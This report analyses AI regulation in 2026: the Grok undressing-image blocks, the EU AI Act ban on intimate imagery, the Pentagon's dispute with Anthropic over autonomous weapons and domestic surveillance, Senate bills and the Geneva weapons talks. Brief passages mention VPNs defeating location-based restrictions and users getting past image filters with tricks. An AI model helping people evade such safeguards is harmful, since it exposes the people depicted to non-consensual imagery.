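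VPNs can also defeat xAI's restriction on undressing images, which applied only if the images were illegal where the user was. Someone in Malaysia might avoid it by appearing to connect from a country that allowed such images, and the victim could still be Malaysian. OpenAI's notices and opt-out forms were less exposed to this problem, because a person looking for an opt-out form has no reason to disguise their location.

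Small markets have little leverage on their own, but they can benefit when larger ones require the same thing. Suppose a filter costs a company $5 million to build and a small country brings in $2 million a year (both figures are invented). The company may leave rather than build the filter for that country alone. If the EU and Britain demand a similar filter, the company will probably build it anyway, and switching it on in the small country costs almost nothing. Malaysia and Indonesia were in roughly this position with Grok. A small country that wanted something unusual would have much less leverage.

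Regulators also lose some of their leverage once the service is back. The Garante required five more months of work on age checks after ChatGPT could return, and Indonesia accepted plans that X still had to carry out. Both could suspend the services again, but officials would first have to notice that the company had not done what it promised, and a second block would disrupt people who had come to rely on the service. South Korea let DeepSeek return even though the company had accepted only some of its recommendations. That may have been reasonable if the remaining points were minor, since insisting on every detail would keep a useful product from people who want it.

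### The EU ban on intimate imagery

The Italian and Korean regulators were enforcing existing privacy laws, so the lasting effect was mainly on the companies' practices. The Grok affair also contributed to a new law. From 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban is separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models. A company that violates Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

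A lawmaker quoted in European Parliament's *AI Act* called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That is accurate for an app whose purpose is to undress people. For other image tools the ban is less absolute, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. If a provider did not intend its system to make such images, the ban applies only when two things are true:

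- the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system;
- the provider lacks reasonable technical safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people report.

Suppose a company sells a general photo editor, and users find that a short instruction reliably removes the clothes from people in any picture. The company did not intend this, but it can foresee it and anyone can reproduce it. If the editor has no filter, the ban applies. If the editor has a good filter and a user gets past it once with an elaborate trick, the ban probably doesn't apply. If the trick spreads and still works a month after people have reported it, the company will have trouble arguing that its safeguards are reasonable.

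X's first replies to Malaysia would probably fail this test, because they relied on user reports, which address misuse only after it happens. The EU wrote into law much the same demand that Malaysia had made in January, though the similarity alone does not show that European lawmakers took it from Malaysia.

The evidence that Grok caused the ban is fairly strong. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify the AI Act, without the ban. The Next Web calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal", and Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* also connects the two. On 11 March 2026 the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such material. France and Spain pushed for a ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the package without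 it.

The ban had other causes besides Grok. Lawmakers were already considering the package, and could add a paragraph to it much faster than they could have passed a separate law. The Commission was also reviewing which AI practices to prohibit, and might have proposed something similar later. It had already missed its August 2025 deadline before Grok's new feature existed. Within Parliament, 57 members from different groups pushed for the ban, and the Greens/EFA group credits its own amendment.

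Parliament and the member states agreed on the package on 7 May, and it became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in July. The Grok affair therefore probably determined when the EU banned these systems, and perhaps whether it banned them at all. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks contributed little, if anything, to the ban, since the lawmakers were responding to images of people in their own countries and to a gap in their own law.

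## What happened to the rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law against fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance with AI, the two uses covered by Anthropic's limits. The EU, by contrast, had responded to the Grok affair with a ban that applies to every provider. The Pentagon was planning for more autonomy in combat, though most of those plans had begun before the dispute with Anthropic. The dispute's clearest influence on general rules is a group of Senate bills, none of which has become law.

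### Directive 3000.09 and the targeting doctrine

The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, although lawyers expected one by June, so the January 2023 version appears to remain in force. Congress would probably learn of a rewrite before the public, because the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

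A rewrite of the directive could change a lot through its definitions alone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that an update would be enough, but that people still cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. For example, a drone might pick out a vehicle, show it to a supervisor and fire unless she cancels within ten seconds. Under the directive, this drone is autonomous because it can attack without further human action. Amodei's limit covers weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and a lawyer could argue that the supervisor is still in the loop. The Pentagon and Anthropic could therefore both sign a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" and still disagree about whether it covers this drone.

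The Pentagon has already revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. It approved the revision in April without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, quotes from a new chapter about the future. At present a human initiates each action, but the chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The drone with the ten-second timer fits that description. The chapter also warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

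A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so both can be accurate. The chapter also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it contains none.

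The doctrine does not replace the directive, so a new autonomous weapon still needs senior approval unless an exception applies. The doctrine may have more effect on contracts, because OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where law or department policy requires human control. The clause would forbid less if the Pentagon's policies let machines operate with less human control.

The dispute with Anthropic probably did not cause the revision. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision came from a "multi-year process", and the Pentagon approved it only two months after Hegseth's ultimatum.

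### The office for responsible AI

The Responsible AI Division, part of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, is the obvious place to write ethical guidelines, but only three of its ten posts are filled. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on 14 October that the division's wider programme had also fallen behind. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April.

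The division also runs a Responsible AI Working Council, where parts of the department can compare problems and solutions. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the GAO that during the gap they had difficulties that more collaboration might have eased. The council still has no charter setting out responsibilities or how often it must meet, and the GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

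The GAO recommended a charter and more staff. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. But officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being reorganised. The GAO can't force the Pentagon to act, so it asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on two earlier recommendations that are still open.

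The reorganisation put the AI office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael negotiated against Anthropic's limits, and he is now also responsible for the staff who teach the department its own limits. He is senior enough to strengthen their division, but the department's AI strategy prioritises speed.

The division's guidelines are fairly weak even when it has the staff to teach them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that the six tenets for responsible AI are "a memo, right, at the end of the day", rather than a department instruction. Six of the ten officials the GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations. This is partly reassuring, because a team that looks for risks should find some.

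Congress requested the review through a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence act, long before the dispute with Anthropic. The vacancies and missed meetings also predate it, so the Pentagon's internal checks were already weak when it told vendors to drop their own restrictions.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the schedule from a memo of 30 November. The planning team, called Project Agincourt, is to:

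- send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December;
- confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December;
- nominate a commander by 7 January 2027;
- have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027.

Its approved mission is mostly about quantity and price. The command is meant to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. A person can fly a drone remotely, so an unmanned weapon is not necessarily autonomous. But each remotely flown drone needs a pilot, so a military that wants very large numbers of them has strong practical reasons to let drones choose targets on their own.

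Hegseth needs a statute to create a new unified combatant command, according to Vincent. Congress could make human approval of strikes a condition of that statute, much as the Pentagon made "any lawful use" a condition of its contracts. The project's leaders have prepared for Congress not to pass one, and wrote that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress has less leverage if delegation gives the new headquarters most of the authority it needs.

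The command has little to do with Anthropic. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already included a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command in its version of the annual defence bill, which it reported in June.

### The bills on the two limits

Three Democratic senators introduced bills in 2026 that would put versions of Anthropic's limits into law. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes them as follows:

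- Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, from March, would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation and forbid the Pentagon to use AI to authorise a nuclear launch.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, from 2 June, would limit what the Pentagon may do with AI in fully autonomous weapons, in surveillance at home and in deploying nuclear weapons. Certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI would need approval from senior officials.
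- Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, from 8 June, would require a designated human commander to keep ultimate authority over any use of force with an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI.

The timing suggests that the dispute prompted at least some of this. Slotkin introduced her bill within weeks of Anthropic's exclusion, and the talks had failed over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The nuclear provisions have a different origin, because Anthropic and the Pentagon were not arguing about nuclear launches.

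Slotkin's bill would probably forbid the drone with the ten-second timer, unless the Pentagon could persuade a court that a supervisor who doesn't cancel a strike has authorised it. Under Schiff's bill, the Pentagon could argue that the supervisor's commander kept ultimate authority because his staff could stop every attack, but it would have to keep records of how the system selected its targets. If the drone hit a school bus, investigators could find out what the supervisor saw and whether ten seconds was long enough to recognise the bus. Gillibrand's restriction might not apply to the drone if "fully autonomous" excludes weapons that a person can override, though an attack could still count as a high-consequence action.

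Schiff's bill would forbid the use of AI to profile people "based solely on constitutionally protected activities", in MeriTalk's words, which is a weaker limit on surveillance than it first appears. An office could not profile Americans only because they had attended a protest, but if it picked out protesters who had also travelled abroad, it could argue that it had not relied solely on the protest.

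The bill would also forbid the Pentagon to acquire personal data in violation of federal privacy protections. This would do little to stop purchases from data brokers, which Amodei complained are often legal. The sentence OpenAI announced in March is stricter on this point because it names commercially acquired data. Gillibrand's bill addresses domestic surveillance more directly, although its effect would depend on how it defined "surveillance".

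A statute would still have advantages over a clause in one company's contract. It would apply to every supplier and to models the Pentagon builds for itself, and the department could not waive it unless Congress allowed waivers. Schiff's bill would also create confidential channels for reporting misuse of AI and protect people who use those channels. Engineers on classified networks now have few safe ways to report a model doing something forbidden. If the protection covered contractors' staff, it could also make limits in private contracts easier to enforce.

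### Incident reports from large suppliers

Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a fourth bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described it as a plan for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill concerns safety commitments and does not address the two disputed usage terms, which may be why it has a Republican sponsor.

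The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* explains that the bill covers only companies that meet two tests. A company must have, or seek, Pentagon contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. An integrator with $150 million in Pentagon AI contracts would be covered if it built its product on ChatGPT, even if it did almost no research itself.

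Covered companies would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights, and recertify this at least every 90 days. They would also have to report material security incidents, such as theft or sabotage of a model. If an incident posed an acute national security risk, the company would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon, which would have seven days to tell the congressional armed services committees.

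The Pentagon justified excluding Anthropic partly by the fear that someone might secretly alter a model. Regular security reports from the company would be a milder way to address part of that fear. They would help most against a spy or a disgruntled employee, because the company would want to catch that person too. They would help much less if the company itself intended the change, since the Pentagon would be relying on the company to report on itself.

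### The defence act for fiscal 2027

Any of these ideas would most likely become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy every year. Congress almost always passes it, so members try to attach other measures to it. This year's act is late. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate committee approved a different version by 18 votes to 9, but the full Senate's 50 to 46 vote to take it up fell short of the 60 votes needed.

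Committee staff have since been negotiating a compromise, although the full Senate has not passed a text. They were still negotiating in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Senator Tim Kaine said in Defense Daily's *Kaine* that he expected the act and the year's defence spending to "get resolved at the same time", which would tie the act to an even harder negotiation.

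There was no final text by the start of December, and no provision on the two limits had become law. Greenberg Traurig's short list of unresolved differences includes the robotic command and limits on defence contractors' share buybacks, but no rule on autonomous strikes or domestic surveillance, though the bills may still contain such rules. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, saw both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and the Senate version in particular has many reporting requirements. Because a duty to report is easier to pass than a ban, a compromise on military AI might well take that form.

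If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both versions expire, and so do the separate bills by Slotkin, Gillibrand, Schiff and Banks. Their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control when the new Congress begins. By 12 November they had at least 255 of the 435 House seats and, with allied independents, at least 55 of the 100 Senate seats. This improves the chances of the three bills on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which all came from Democrats, but passage is not guaranteed because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. On the November count, supporters could need 35 more votes in the House and 12 in the Senate. A limit inside the defence act would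 be harder to veto, because the president would have to reject the whole act.

The new majority can demand information without passing legislation. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, plans to examine "contracts and other financial support awarded to private companies". Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) also expects intense scrutiny of the administration's contracting. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, so they could try to get the classified-network agreements that Senator Warren requested in July.

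A lack of funding may slow autonomous weapons sooner than any rule on human control, and lawmakers could delay a large drone force without voting on whether a machine may choose its own targets. The administration asked for $350 billion of its defence budget through a separate bill that could pass on Republican votes alone. Legal 500 lists about $238 billion of programmes in that request, including $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, an effort to buy drones in bulk, but the House's budget plan leaves room for only $60 billion. Republicans on the Senate spending committee have since proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the request into ordinary spending, which would help only some of the programmes. The Pentagon is also working under a temporary funding law, in force until 11 December, that generally stops it from starting new programmes.

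### Allies that depend on American vendors

Both the vendors' terms and Washington's treatment of the vendors create problems for allied governments. Rosen warned in March that Anthropic's designation could cause legal and financial trouble for members of NATO and of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Some of them had built Claude into shared platforms and joint programmes, and did not know whether they could keep using it, who would pay to remove it or how soon Washington might insist on its removal.

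Suppose a contractor sells planning software that includes Claude to both the Pentagon and the British Ministry of Defence. The American designation does not directly forbid the British from using Claude. But the contractor must remove Claude from the Pentagon's version, and it may decide that maintaining two versions would cost too much. Britain would then lose the model because of a contract dispute between two other parties.

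American vendors' usage limits may not help allied governments much either. OpenAI's published surveillance clauses protect Americans, so a European ministry that wanted the same protection for its own citizens would have to negotiate it separately.

A government can reduce this dependence by buying from a domestic developer, as France has done. The French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral in January 2026, before Hegseth's ultimatum, so the dispute cannot have caused the agreement. A domestic developer can still impose a usage policy, but the government can regulate the developer, and no foreign official can order it out of the supply chain. An ally could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no vendor could switch it off, though the model might be less capable. It is hard to tell how many governments have changed their purchases since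 February because of what happened to Anthropic.

Rosen thought China might be the only clear winner from the dispute. Commentators close to the Chinese state presented it as proof that American AI suppliers are unstable, and countries choosing between American and Chinese technology will have noticed. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to China, because although a Chinese developer is unlikely to defy its own military in public, foreign buyers have to consider what else it would do at Beijing's request.

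### The Geneva talks

A treaty on autonomous weapons could bind armies regardless of who supplies their software. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, 128 countries have ratified the convention. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

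Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference did not agree, and early on 21 November it instead gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saying the path to a binding instrument "is still open".

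The experts can now draft provisions, which is some progress, but a country that dislikes the draft can still refuse to make it binding. Activists blamed the weak result mainly on Russia, but also on the United States. Both countries are leading developers of autonomous weapons and want more freedom to build them. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

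The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. This is stricter than Anthropic's limit in one important way. The treaty would ban weapons that directly target people however well they worked, while Amodei's objection would be much weaker if models became reliable enough.

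The supporters could also write a treaty in the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, or at a separate conference, as other groups of states did for landmines and cluster munitions. In October, 163 states backed a resolution for negotiations in a General Assembly committee. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined, and the ones with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out. It might still influence those countries if their allies refused to take part in joint operations that used the forbidden weapons.

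The experts' two years of talks in Geneva end in late 2028, about a year after the Pentagon wants its autonomous warfare command to be operating. The talks do not cover domestic surveillance, so even a perfect result would settle only one of Anthropic's two limits, the one on autonomous weapons.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth and Michael argued that companies should not decide how an elected government uses lawful tools. Rosen is more critical of the Pentagon, but she also thinks contracts are no substitute for proper rules. A company negotiates its limits in private, whereas Congress can hear classified evidence from several sides before it writes a rule.

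The person who answers for a decision should generally have the power to make it, which also favors commanders over suppliers. If a strike kills civilians unlawfully, the officer who ordered it may face a court martial, while the supplier's staff probably will not. MeriTalk reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said human operators remain responsible for decisions to use force in the war with Iran.

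That argument depends on commanders understanding the AI system. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that service members need to recognise when they should not hand a decision to an AI system. Otherwise they may defer to it. An officer who approves forty targets an hour from a ranked list is legally responsible but may not be exercising much judgment. Most posts in the unit that should help train such officers are vacant.

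Defenders of vendor limits can fairly reply that the models are already in use, while the bills have not passed, the directive allows waivers, and the Geneva talks have two more years to run. A company that refuses one use is also not making law for anyone, because the government can buy from another supplier.

This reply is weakest when no other company sells a comparable product. Anthropic's refusal constrained the military until other frontier models were available on the military's classified networks. Competition therefore tends to weaken a vendor's limits, which tend to be most effective when the vendor has a degree of power that should worry a democracy.

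A refusal can still achieve something in the second case. Anthropic's refusal made a private negotiation public. Customers then pressed OpenAI for better wording, and senators wrote bills. Quietly accepting "any lawful use" would not have prompted any of this. A government that punishes public refusals may therefore deprive its legislature of useful warnings, whichever side is right about the limits.

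The case for leaving the decision to officials is weaker on the reliability of weapons than on surveillance, because a developer knows better than a general how its model fails. But the Pentagon could use that knowledge without giving the company a veto. The developer could state which uses it has tested, as a crane's manufacturer states the heaviest load it has tested, and a named officer would have to sign and take responsibility before using the model for anything else. Anthropic might find this too weak, since a tired officer can easily sign a form, but the form would at least record who approved the use.

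Surveillance is different because the model may do the job well. The dispute is over how much privacy Americans should have from their government, and Anthropic has no special expertise in that. Officials can add that the law on purchased data partly reflects a choice by Congress. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying many kinds of data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. Officials can therefore argue that a company overrides elected lawmakers if it writes into a contract a ban that they considered and did not enact.

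Anthropic's side can respond that a majority of the House wanted the limit, and that the Senate's failure to vote did not amount to approving mass analysis of Americans' data. Few members in 2024 could have known how little it would soon cost to do that analysis with a model. In this view, a vendor's limit keeps the question open until Congress decides, whereas a surveillance programme already running gains users and defenders who make it harder to stop.

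A contract could reflect both points with a limit that ends once Congress legislates on the subject, whatever it decides. This would keep the company from substituting its view for the law indefinitely and the Pentagon from treating an outdated law as permission. The Pentagon would still dislike any supplier restricting it during a war, but it would know that it could remove the restriction only by making its case to Congress.
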